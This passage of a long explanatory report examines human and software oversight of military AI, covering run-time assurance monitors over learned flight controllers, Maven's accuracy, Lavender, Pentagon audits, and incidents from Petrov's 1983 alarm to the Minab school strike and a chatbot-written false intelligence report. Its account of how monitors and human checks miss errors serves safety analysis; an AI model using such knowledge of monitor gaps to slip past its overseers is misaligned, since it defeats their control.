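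Trained crews might do better or worse than the cadets. Crews know their equipment, can ask for another sensor and have colleagues to consult, all of which should lower m. But they also work when tired or frightened, under orders and sometimes under fire. The cadets risked nothing, and they received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course for finishing the survey. The researchers also spread wrong answers at random across easy and hard pictures. In service, people and classifiers tend to fail on the same poor pictures, so a crew's e could be higher than any in the table.

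Even an experiment with serving personnel may not reproduce the conditions of a campaign. The Israeli participants showed no automation bias, yet *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a report by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI targeting system called Lavender early in the Gaza war. Kahn and colleagues think the claim in early reporting that operators had only seconds to decide is probably incorrect. The experiment and the report could still both be broadly right, because an officer who is sceptical of one recommendation in a survey may approve the hundredth of a shift with much less thought, particularly if commanders have already decided what error rate they will accept.

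## Field trials, safeguards and audits

Where engineers can state safety as a physical limit, a second piece of software, rather than a person, can check a learned model. The US Air Force has tried this in flight. There is much less evidence about targeting systems in use, and most of it comes from officers' remarks to reporters, test reports that reached the press, anonymous soldiers and government auditors.

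### A fallback that engineers can verify

Run-time assurance places a simpler, verified monitor over a learned controller. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version in 2001 under the name Simplex. In an aircraft, the following cycle repeats many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as a steeper dive.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the aircraft, and whether a simple fallback manoeuvre could still keep it above a minimum height from there.
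3. If the fallback could do so, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, the monitor blocks the command and the fallback flies the aircraft.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the limit by an extra margin, the monitor returns control to the learned controller. Without that margin, control could flicker back and forth between the two.

The monitor and fallback keep the aircraft from hitting the ground whatever the learned controller proposes. Let S be the set of all combinations of position, speed and attitude from which the fallback can avoid the ground. The flight starts in S. The monitor passes a command only if the next state is also in S. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and by the definition of S it can still avoid the ground. The aircraft therefore never leaves S.

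As with human checks, errors get through at rate p × m, but m is now the share of dangerous commands that the monitor fails to block. If m is tiny, p can be large. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the fallback, the sensors, the terrain map and the prediction of how the aircraft will move. This is a lot of work, but they have long experience of it and don't need to understand a neural network to do it.

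The limit is usually more complicated than a fixed height. If an aircraft dives at speed v and angle γ, takes t seconds to roll upright and then pulls out along an arc with net acceleration a, it loses a height of about

h = v × t × sin γ + (v²/a) × (1 − cos γ).

At 250 metres a second, with one second to roll and a net pull of four times gravity, an aircraft loses about 340 metres recovering from a 30-degree dive and about 1,000 metres recovering from a 60-degree dive. A monitor that intervened at a fixed height would therefore interrupt a lot of harmless flying if set to 1,000 metres, or act too late in the steep dive if set to 340.

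The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on the F-16 fighter in 2014, works on this principle. It continually compares a predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain. When recovery is about to become impossible, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times gravity. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled his diving aircraft out before it hit the ground. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

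This system overrides a human pilot, but it shows that a verified fallback can rescue an aircraft from a controller whose behaviour nobody can predict. A learned controller is much like an unconscious pilot in that respect. The designers ranked avoiding collisions below doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. This order is sensible because pilots who meet constant false interventions will want to switch the system off.

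### Learned controllers in a fighter

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experimental flight software. In December 2022, researchers working with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, first let controllers trained by machine learning fly it. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the researchers had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software by September 2023.

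In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then tried offensive ones, and finally had the aircraft meet nose to nose, within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the learned controller, and the aircraft could also disconnect experimental software automatically when it exceeded set limits. DARPA reported that the safety pilots did not have to use their switch during the dogfights, but it did not announce who won.

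Avoiding a collision in the air was itself an achievement. In a simulated contest that DARPA held in 2020, a learned controller from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds, partly through head-on gun attacks that pilots' training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide. Training a controller only to win does not teach it to follow such a rule. For real flights, developers had to include the rule in the controller's training or enforce it through a separate limit on the controller's actions.

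The flights are much weaker evidence about how often the learned controllers would fail. Even if all 21 had been dogfights without an intervention, the rule of three would put the 95 per cent upper bound on the intervention rate at 3/21, or one flight in seven. The software also kept changing, so the flights did not all test the same system. The safety pilots never had to stop the software in a dogfight, so the trial gives no estimate of m for them, or of how often they would have stopped it in time.

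The X-62A trials show that a team can change learned software quickly and keep flying it near another aircraft, provided that the system has safeguards outside the learned part. This is an advantage for an armed force that wants new models within days, but the approach works only for the hazards that the safeguards cover.

### Where no limit can be written

An aircraft can measure its height, speed and distance from another aircraft. The strike cell's monitor would have to determine whether a vehicle is a bus or a building is a school, which no instrument can measure. A second image classifier would be no easier to verify than the first, and both might fail in the same haze. The strike cell has a good fallback, which is not to attack, but it lacks a monitor that can detect when that fallback is needed.

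A list of protected sites partly solves the problem because the software then only has to check locations. It can reliably block a weapon from being sent within 200 metres of a school, but only if someone has listed the school and kept the list up to date. A building's status can change. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the school in Minab, Iran, that a Tomahawk missile hit in 2026 had once been inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard compound, until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The missile's speed, course and aim point could all have passed a monitor's checks.

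Run-time assurance can make part of a weapon safer because a verified monitor can enforce the limits on time and area that Directive 3000.09 requires.

### Maven against human analysts

The best-known American system for finding targets is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. It detects and identifies objects in pictures and video so that commands can find them and direct analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

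The most useful public figures on Maven's accuracy come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The corps' human analysts correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, and Maven about 60 per cent. In snow, Maven's figure could drop below 30 per cent. Bloomberg attributed the comparison to the corps, which used Maven and had no obvious reason to make it look bad. But the figures came without the number of pictures, the test conditions or the number of false alarms, so they are closer to a well-informed estimate than to the results of a published trial. No later comparison with human analysts appears to be public. These figures are now more than two years old, and the models have very probably improved since.

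An accuracy of 60 per cent does not make Maven useless, because the result depends on how people use it. Suppose that the analysts and the software fail independently. If the analysts search every picture themselves and Maven also searches, the two together miss a tank only when both miss it:

1 − (0.16 × 0.40) ≈ 94 per cent found.

If the analysts look only at the objects that Maven has flagged, a tank has to pass both:

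0.84 × 0.60 ≈ 50 per cent found.

The second arrangement finds fewer tanks than analysts working alone, though it may take far less time. If people and software miss the same tanks, the first figure falls towards 84 per cent and the second rises towards 60. The second arrangement is tempting, especially when there are too many pictures for people to search, because Maven is meant to direct analysts to unusual activity. Under this arrangement, the 40 tanks in 100 that Maven misses become errors of omission.

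Commanders value Maven mainly for its speed. In 2024 Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps using Maven could match the targeting output of a cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At that rate each person handles about 100 times as many targets, which leaves much less time to check each one unless the software has removed nearly all the other work.

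Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg in the same month that Maven had helped it find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024. Schuyler Moore, its chief technology officer, said that people checked the software's output at every stage. She also said that, in an exercise, a program that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon to use often fell short of human planners. This was an unusually frank remark from an operator with no product to sell. Her account does not include how many of Maven's wrong identifications people caught at each stage.

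### Failures at Anduril's trials

Companies seldom publish their failed tests. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 on several failures involving Anduril, an American defence company that sells drones and the Lattice software that coordinates them. During a Navy exercise off California in May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice rejected their commands and idled as a safety measure, which left them drifting. Sailors warned in a report that the problems endangered other vessels and could cause deaths. In August, a test in Oregon of Anvil, an interceptor that rams hostile drones, started a fire that burned 22 acres. The newspaper also reported that Ukrainian troops had stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after some crashed or missed their targets.

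Anduril replied that such setbacks are normal in weapons development and do not reveal fundamental faults in its technology. It said that it tests constantly, fails often and corrects what it finds. That is a reasonable answer to the fire and to a drifting boat on a test range, since trials are meant to find faults. It is less persuasive for Altius, because Ukrainian soldiers were already depending on it in a war.

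The boats went into a fail-stop state, as their designers intended, but stopping created a hazard because a moving boat can hit a stationary one in its path. Stopping is therefore a safe fallback only if the surroundings allow it. A dozen independent faults in one exercise would be unlikely, so a single shared flaw is the more likely cause. An enemy who learned to trigger that flaw could immobilise a whole group at once.

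None of this shows that a learned model was at fault. The reported trouble with the boats involved commands and the response to them, which are matters of conventional software and communications. A programme that tested only an image classifier's accuracy would have missed it.

### Lavender

The Israeli system Lavender is the most disturbing reported case of a system being used with a known error rate. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

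The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people by hand and found the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. Commanders then approved it for general use. Some errors reportedly involved police or civil-defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, or phones that had changed hands.

An error rate of 10 per cent among 37,000 people would mean that 3,700 were wrongly marked. If the sample contained 30 errors among 300 people, the true rate could plausibly have been from about 7 to 14 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people. Not everyone whom Lavender marked was attacked, so these are not estimates of wrongful deaths, and they exclude relatives and neighbours. The officers said that commanders accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and many more for a senior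 one.

The sources also said that people spent little time on each name. One said he spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, compared with 37,000 hours at an hour each. Listening for a man's voice can reveal that the system has marked a woman by mistake, but not that it has marked a policeman or a man who has borrowed a phone. If women made up one in ten of the system's errors (an invented figure) and the check found all of them, m would still be 0.9.

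The reported procedure in effect replaced checks on individuals with a check on a sample. A sample of several hundred is enough to estimate p well, but it does not identify errors outside the sample. Catching those depended on the later check, which was apparently brief because the sample had looked good enough. An error rate of 10 per cent might be tolerable for software that suggests whom an analyst should investigate, but it is much harder to accept when the output goes almost straight to a strike.

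The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one, and said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It added that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the military's own rules. Kahn and colleagues also doubt that operators had only seconds to decide.

The disagreement is partly about wording, since a database that ranked people by their links to militants could fit both descriptions. The more substantial dispute is over what analysts did. Testimony from six officers with direct experience is better evidence than a single leak, and their accounts are specific. But the officers were anonymous, and no outside investigator has published the sample, the scores or the approval records. The officers' account could be true even if a rule required analysts to verify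 each target, since analysts may have broken the rule or treated a few seconds as verification. Settling the question would require the time stamps on the approvals and a record of what evidence each analyst opened.

### What the auditors found

The GAO report of 14 October 2026 examines how the Pentagon applies its "Responsible AI" policy. The department has used that name since 2021 for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The policy has six tenets, covering areas including oversight, testing and setting requirements. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the department has signalled that it wants the tenets followed, but in a memo that lacks the force of a formal instruction. Her comments appear in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story.

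Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post, lists the ten parts as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. According to AiF's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a Russian newspaper article, the projects include sensors to help the Army's future XM30 combat vehicle detect drones, target recognition on uncrewed naval vessels, and a network of AI agents to help small Marine units make decisions when they lose contact with their commanders.

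The table below shows the answers most relevant to safety. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the fuller breakdown. The last column shows what the 95 per cent range for the share of all Pentagon projects would be if GAO had chosen the ten at random.

| Question about the project | Answers | Range if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no | 26 to 88% with identified risks |
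| Do its requirements align with the tenets? | 4 said that none did | 12 to 74% with none |
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know | 7 to 65% not knowing |

GAO did not choose the ten projects at random, and it warns that the results do not generalise to the rest of the department, so even these very wide ranges understate the uncertainty. The ten are also a small sample, as officials had counted 378 projects by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher.

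Four counterexamples would still be enough to refute a claim that every AI project has requirements in line with the tenets, and the answers also show what kinds of problem occur. Bot Mutiny reports complaints from an Air Force official that suppliers were not transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models, and from a Marine Corps official that the department's Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems. Both problems are serious for a targeting model, which is likely to come from a private company and run on a classified network.

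Every system that identifies targets has operational risks, so the six officials who had identified some had at least looked for them, and are not necessarily the ones to worry about. The four whose offices had identified none may have had harmless or very early projects, or may not have looked. As Czyz pointed out, some of the ten projects were at an early stage, which could also explain some of the missing requirements.

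Uncertainty about monitoring is harder to excuse. Without monitoring, a unit may not notice distribution shift until the resulting errors have caused harm. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 already requires the services to watch for changes that call for new tests. However, the survey covered plans, and an official who did not know of any monitoring might have had a colleague who did.

There was more progress in written guidance. Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies there or begun to, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities. These answers do not include a project's error rate or the share of errors that its operators catch. An office could answer every question well and still field a classifier that labels buses as armoured carriers, although it would be more likely to discover the problem than an office that answered poorly.

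### Fewer people to do the testing

According to the same report, the Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. With 378 projects, that is one person for every 126. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 implementation plan were still unfinished in April.

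A working council where the services compare problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had faced difficulties in that period that cooperation could have eased. The council is meant to resolve problems such as different offices interpreting the same guidance differently, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

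GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing, and the Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. Neither would require a programme to measure how its operators perform, but a fully staffed division would be better able to ask for such measurements.

The division's parent, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, has also lost some of its independence. Until August 2025 it reported to the deputy secretary of defense, but it now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also responsible for the board that can waive testing rules. The January strategy changed the meaning of "Responsible AI". According to GAO, the term now includes using models without usage-policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. Anthropic's dispute with the department was about such constraints.

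The largest reduction came in May 2025, when Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and end its contractor support. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's buyers would judge whether it works under realistic conditions. Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The office had issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, five months before the order.

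Hegseth's argument has some merit, because the office mostly oversees tests that the services run, and those tests continue. Duplicate paperwork can delay a useful weapon without making it safer. But the services also want the weapons, and a service that has promised a new drone by a certain date has a reason to test it in easy conditions. An outside tester can insist on snow, jamming and a civilian bus among the tanks. With half the staff, the office can do that for fewer programmes, while the number of AI projects is growing.

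The armed services do some testing themselves. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes how an Army research centre adapted its target-recognition software with an operational unit and used soldiers' comments to refine it. The centre trains its models on images from many environments to find camouflaged targets in poor conditions, and plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Involving soldiers early is a good way to learn how people will use a system. But the centre is testing software it developed, and the announcement includes no accuracy figure that outsiders could compare with Maven's 60 per cent.

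Even when a programme learns from a failed test, the lesson may not reach other programmes. GAO's audit *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) urged federal agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. The Pentagon was among the agencies whose policies did not require this.

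## What incident investigations found

Auditors can count the offices that plan to monitor a system, but usually only an incident investigation shows what an officer saw on a screen and how long they had to decide. Four incidents left enough evidence to compare. A Soviet false alarm in 1983 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 involved conventional software. A strike on an Iranian school and a false report about a Chinese ship, both in 2026, involved newer AI tools, although it is doubtful whether a model made the error that led to the school's destruction.

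### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the command bunker south of Moscow, saw a launch warning on his screens, and the computer gave it the highest reliability rating. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

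American missiles would have arrived in less than half an hour, and the Soviet leadership would have needed much of that time to make its own decision. After about five minutes, Petrov reported a false alarm. He explained why in interviews many years later. His training had taught him to expect an attack with hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him. The system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars had not detected anything either, although this was weak evidence because real missiles would still have been below their horizon. He said he was never certain and put the odds at about even.

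Bayes' rule shows why his doubts were reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an American attack on any one night was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. If a real attack was sure to trigger the alarm, the chance that an alarm meant an attack was

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1 per cent.

If a warning of only five missiles was also ten times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, the chance of a real attack falls to about 0.1 per cent. The computer's reliability rating reflected neither point because it covered only the satellite signal. Petrov also considered whether an attack of this kind was plausible.

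The evidence for this famous story is limited. It comes mainly from Petrov's own memory, supported by General Yuri Votintsev, a retired commander of Soviet missile defence who made the incident public in the 1990s. No investigation report is available. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that the Soviet Union would never have used nuclear weapons based on data from a single system, because radars and other sources had to confirm an attack. Russia has an interest in making that claim, but if it is true, Petrov was one of several checks, and nobody can know whether the others would have prevented a mistaken launch.

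### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires at both aircraft and missiles. In 2003 its computer classified the objects on its radar by features such as speed, height and path, using rules that engineers had written. The crew could run it in semi-automatic mode, where it fired only after a crew member approved (a human in the loop), or in automatic mode, where it fired unless a crew member stopped it (a human on the loop).

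On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing its crew of two. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the operators saw what appeared to be an incoming missile. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. According to the British board of inquiry, the operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited what they could learn from other units.

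The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and included little on recognising false alarms.

On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes that a commander ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar had also locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and destroyed it without hurting anyone.

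The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, issued a summary of its findings in 2005. It considered Patriot a substantial success against Iraq's ballistic missiles, of which the system had engaged nine. It attributed the shootdowns to a combination of faults. The electronic identification of friendly aircraft worked poorly, units shared too little information about what was in the air, and the operating procedure was largely automatic, while the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The identification problem had appeared in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

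The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while some 60 Patriot units were deployed, so the units must have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The failure rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per sortie, per observation or per engagement. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about 1 in 20,000. If there were 2 million observations, the rate is one in a million, the same as the invented target used earlier for the strike cell. Patriot fired on nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against its own side. A programme could truthfully report only the rate per observation and leave a commander unprepared for how many of the engagements would be against friendly aircraft.

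John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the crews' part in the shootdowns. The general who requested the study had complained of "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Hawley put less blame on the individuals. He argued, and repeated in a 2017 report called *Patriot Wars*, that the Army had automated the work without considering what would be left for people to do, and then trained them mainly in routine drills. When a machine is nearly always right, people are poor at spotting the rare moment when they must intervene, and drills do not teach them to do so. He wanted crews with enough expertise to question the computer, which takes much longer to develop than speed at the console.

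In the terms of the experiments on cadets and volunteers, training people to trust the system increases d, their tendency to drop a correct answer and follow the machine. Missing communications equipment increases e, the share of the machine's errors that the crew would have made alone, because a crew without another source can hardly form a correct opinion. More sceptical training alone might therefore not have saved the Tornado, but a rule to wait a few seconds longer might have.

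Of the four cases, Patriot has the best evidence. Official investigators in two countries reached similar conclusions about trust in the automation, although the Defense Science Board released only a summary of its report.

Neither the Soviet system nor Patriot contained a learned model, which made their failures easier to investigate. Engineers could trace the Soviet alarm to reflected sunlight and the Tornado's classification to overly broad criteria, then change the software. If a learned classifier had labelled the Tornado a missile, they might have found only that "missile" received the highest score. An officer who has a high-confidence verdict, little supporting evidence and a deadline, as in both cases, is in much the same position whether the verdict comes from written rules or from training data.

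### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Straight Arrow News cites different counts from Amnesty International (156 dead, 120 of them children) and Iranian state media (at least 168 children and 14 teachers dead).

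The error began with an outdated record in the American targeting database, which still listed the building as a military facility. By 2016, a fence separated the building from the Revolutionary Guard compound and it had its own entrance. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. One intelligence analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main database. The American government therefore had the correct information for about seven years without updating the targeting record.

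That record went into the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that Central Command uses to manage targeting, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. The staff who reviewed it apparently saw an entry for a Revolutionary Guard site, compiled with the other target information. How much imagery each of them opened is not publicly known.

The staff had little time to prepare the target list. The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The staff had drawn up the list in the days before the strikes, but officials told the Los Angeles Times that much of the work of preparing proposed lists took several minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Even a small proportion of outdated records does serious harm at this scale. If 1 per cent of the records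 were obsolete (an invented figure), a list of 1,000 targets would contain 10 such records. The Russian news site 72news.ru, citing The Atlantic, reports that American forces hit 13,000 targets in the first weeks, and 1 per cent of that would be 130.

#### The model, the data and the people who relied on them

There is no public evidence that a model misidentified the school. The label came from a database entry that had been accurate when the building was part of the compound. In the only public comparison, Maven was much less accurate than human analysts at recognising objects, but this may have had no bearing on the strike. Even a perfect image classifier would have made a difference only if someone had used it to compare the old record with recent pictures. Software may have helped give the site a high priority, but a high ranking would be correct for a site recorded as a naval headquarters.

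The data were certainly wrong. This was a slow form of distribution shift, in which the site changed but its description was not updated. The usual measures of a model's robustness would not detect it, because they test performance on altered inputs and rely on the testers knowing the right answer.

Nobody corrected the data because of misplaced reliance on Maven. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but added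 that users often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

Palantir has an obvious interest in this position, but it fits what is known, and it describes a dangerous arrangement. If software and staff each caught 90 per cent of stale records independently, 1 in 100 would get past both. If the staff leave the checking to software that was never designed to do it, every stale record gets through, even though an organisation chart would still show several layers of review. In that case, m is 1 for this kind of error.

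Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led Project Maven, puts the responsibility on people. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Central Command had a duty to check its intelligence, but the military had spent years losing the specialists who knew how to do so.

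#### Warnings and missing reviewers

According to Straight Arrow News, sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were outdated and needed review. Three people familiar with the decisions said senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the attack on the school.

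Both accounts could be true, since a warning in a database may not have been visible to everyone working in Maven, but they imply different remedies. If the staff received no warning, better software or a connected database might have prevented the strike. A more accurate warning would not have helped if commanders saw the original one and were unwilling to act on any warning. It would also help to know how many records carried such warnings, because a commander who sees 10 flagged records out of 1,000 knows which ones to check, but could easily dismiss 600 flags as a sign that the whole database is old.

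Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose staff might have objected, by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten members to one, though Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that the command later refilled a handful of the posts for the Iran campaign. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine, and they involved mapping civilian activity around a target and looking for less dangerous ways to attack. The officials who described the inquiry to the Los Angeles Times attributed the lack of a review both to the cuts and to a decision to keep the team out of planning. It is uncertain whether a review would have identified the school, but people whose job was to look for civilians would have been less likely than most to rely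 on the compound's old label.

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, looking for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said these functions have already caught some anomalies. The change is sensible and shows that the check the staff expected was technically possible. But the functions can compare only the information they can reach, so they would still miss a note in an unconnected system. They may also lead future officers to assume that the software has done their checking for them.

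#### An inquiry without a report

The Pentagon began its full investigation in March. Officials said in the autumn that it had been nearly complete for several months, though the department still described it as ongoing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to delay publication until after the elections at the earliest. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks the report's release. The elections have passed, but the report does not appear to have been published. On 22 November, 72news.ru said the reasons for the strike were still undisclosed.

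The public account depends on unnamed officials, although several of them took part in the inquiry. The Los Angeles Times spoke to more than two dozen other people about targeting procedures and background. The Straits Times attributes very similar findings to a Bloomberg investigation, but this is probably the same reporting, so it should not count as separate confirmation. CNN's sources may be different people. The evidence that the school was recognisable is much stronger, because anyone can examine the commercial satellite images.

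A United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It saw reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The mission did not need to settle the role of AI to reach these conclusions, because the duty to verify the target rests with the attackers, whatever they believed their software was checking.

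### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false claim in an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

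An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, so the distinction may matter little.

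#### How the format hid the source

The second use of AI made the false statement about the cargo much harder to catch, though as far as anyone has reported, it did not add another. Anyone looking at the chatbot's answer in its original window would have known where it came from. In the new version, the claim was "formatted like any other" report, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and commanders treated it as accurate. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the format as one that military decision-makers are used to trusting.

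That habit normally makes sense, because officers cannot investigate every report and analysts have usually checked what appears in that format. Software can now produce the format without anyone checking the contents. The mixture of sources made the problem worse, because a report that refers to both a manifest and intercepted communications seems to have two kinds of evidence behind it. If the chatbot invented the connection between them, neither source supported the conclusion.

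If the reports had been labelled to show the chatbot's contribution, officers would have known which ones to check most closely. In a hypothetical example, a command receives 1,000 reports. Analysts wrote 900 in the usual way, and 45 of these are wrong. The other 100 repeat unchecked chatbot answers, and 40 of these are wrong. Labels would let officers examine those 100 and find 40 errors, whereas officers who examined 100 reports at random would find only 8 or 9 on average.

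#### Caught at the last moment

The operation was well advanced by the time officials looked more closely at the report. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), four people told CNN that the military had begun planning to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said aircraft were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

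According to the Indian Express, more experienced analysts went back to the underlying information and found the mistake. The most important missing detail is what prompted them to do so. If a standing rule requires such a review before any boarding, the check worked as intended, though late. But the next false report may get through if this review happened only because one officer was curious. The outcome also depended on the evidence still being available. With only the finished report, and not the manifest or the intercepts, a team could have judged how plausible the claim was but could not have traced the error.

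The analyst read the chatbot's answer, and commanders read the report and began to act on it, before anyone noticed the problem. Adding more readers helps little when each relies on the one before. The commanders were not an independent check on the analyst, since they trusted the report largely because an analyst had issued it.

One of CNN's sources said that chatbots had produced similar false claims elsewhere in the intelligence community. Officials also described pressure on analysts to produce and share information faster. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, several sources thought that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough. These older colleagues may be right, but no measurements support their impression. It is better established that different parts of the government use different tools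 under different rules, with no single standard for verifying their output.

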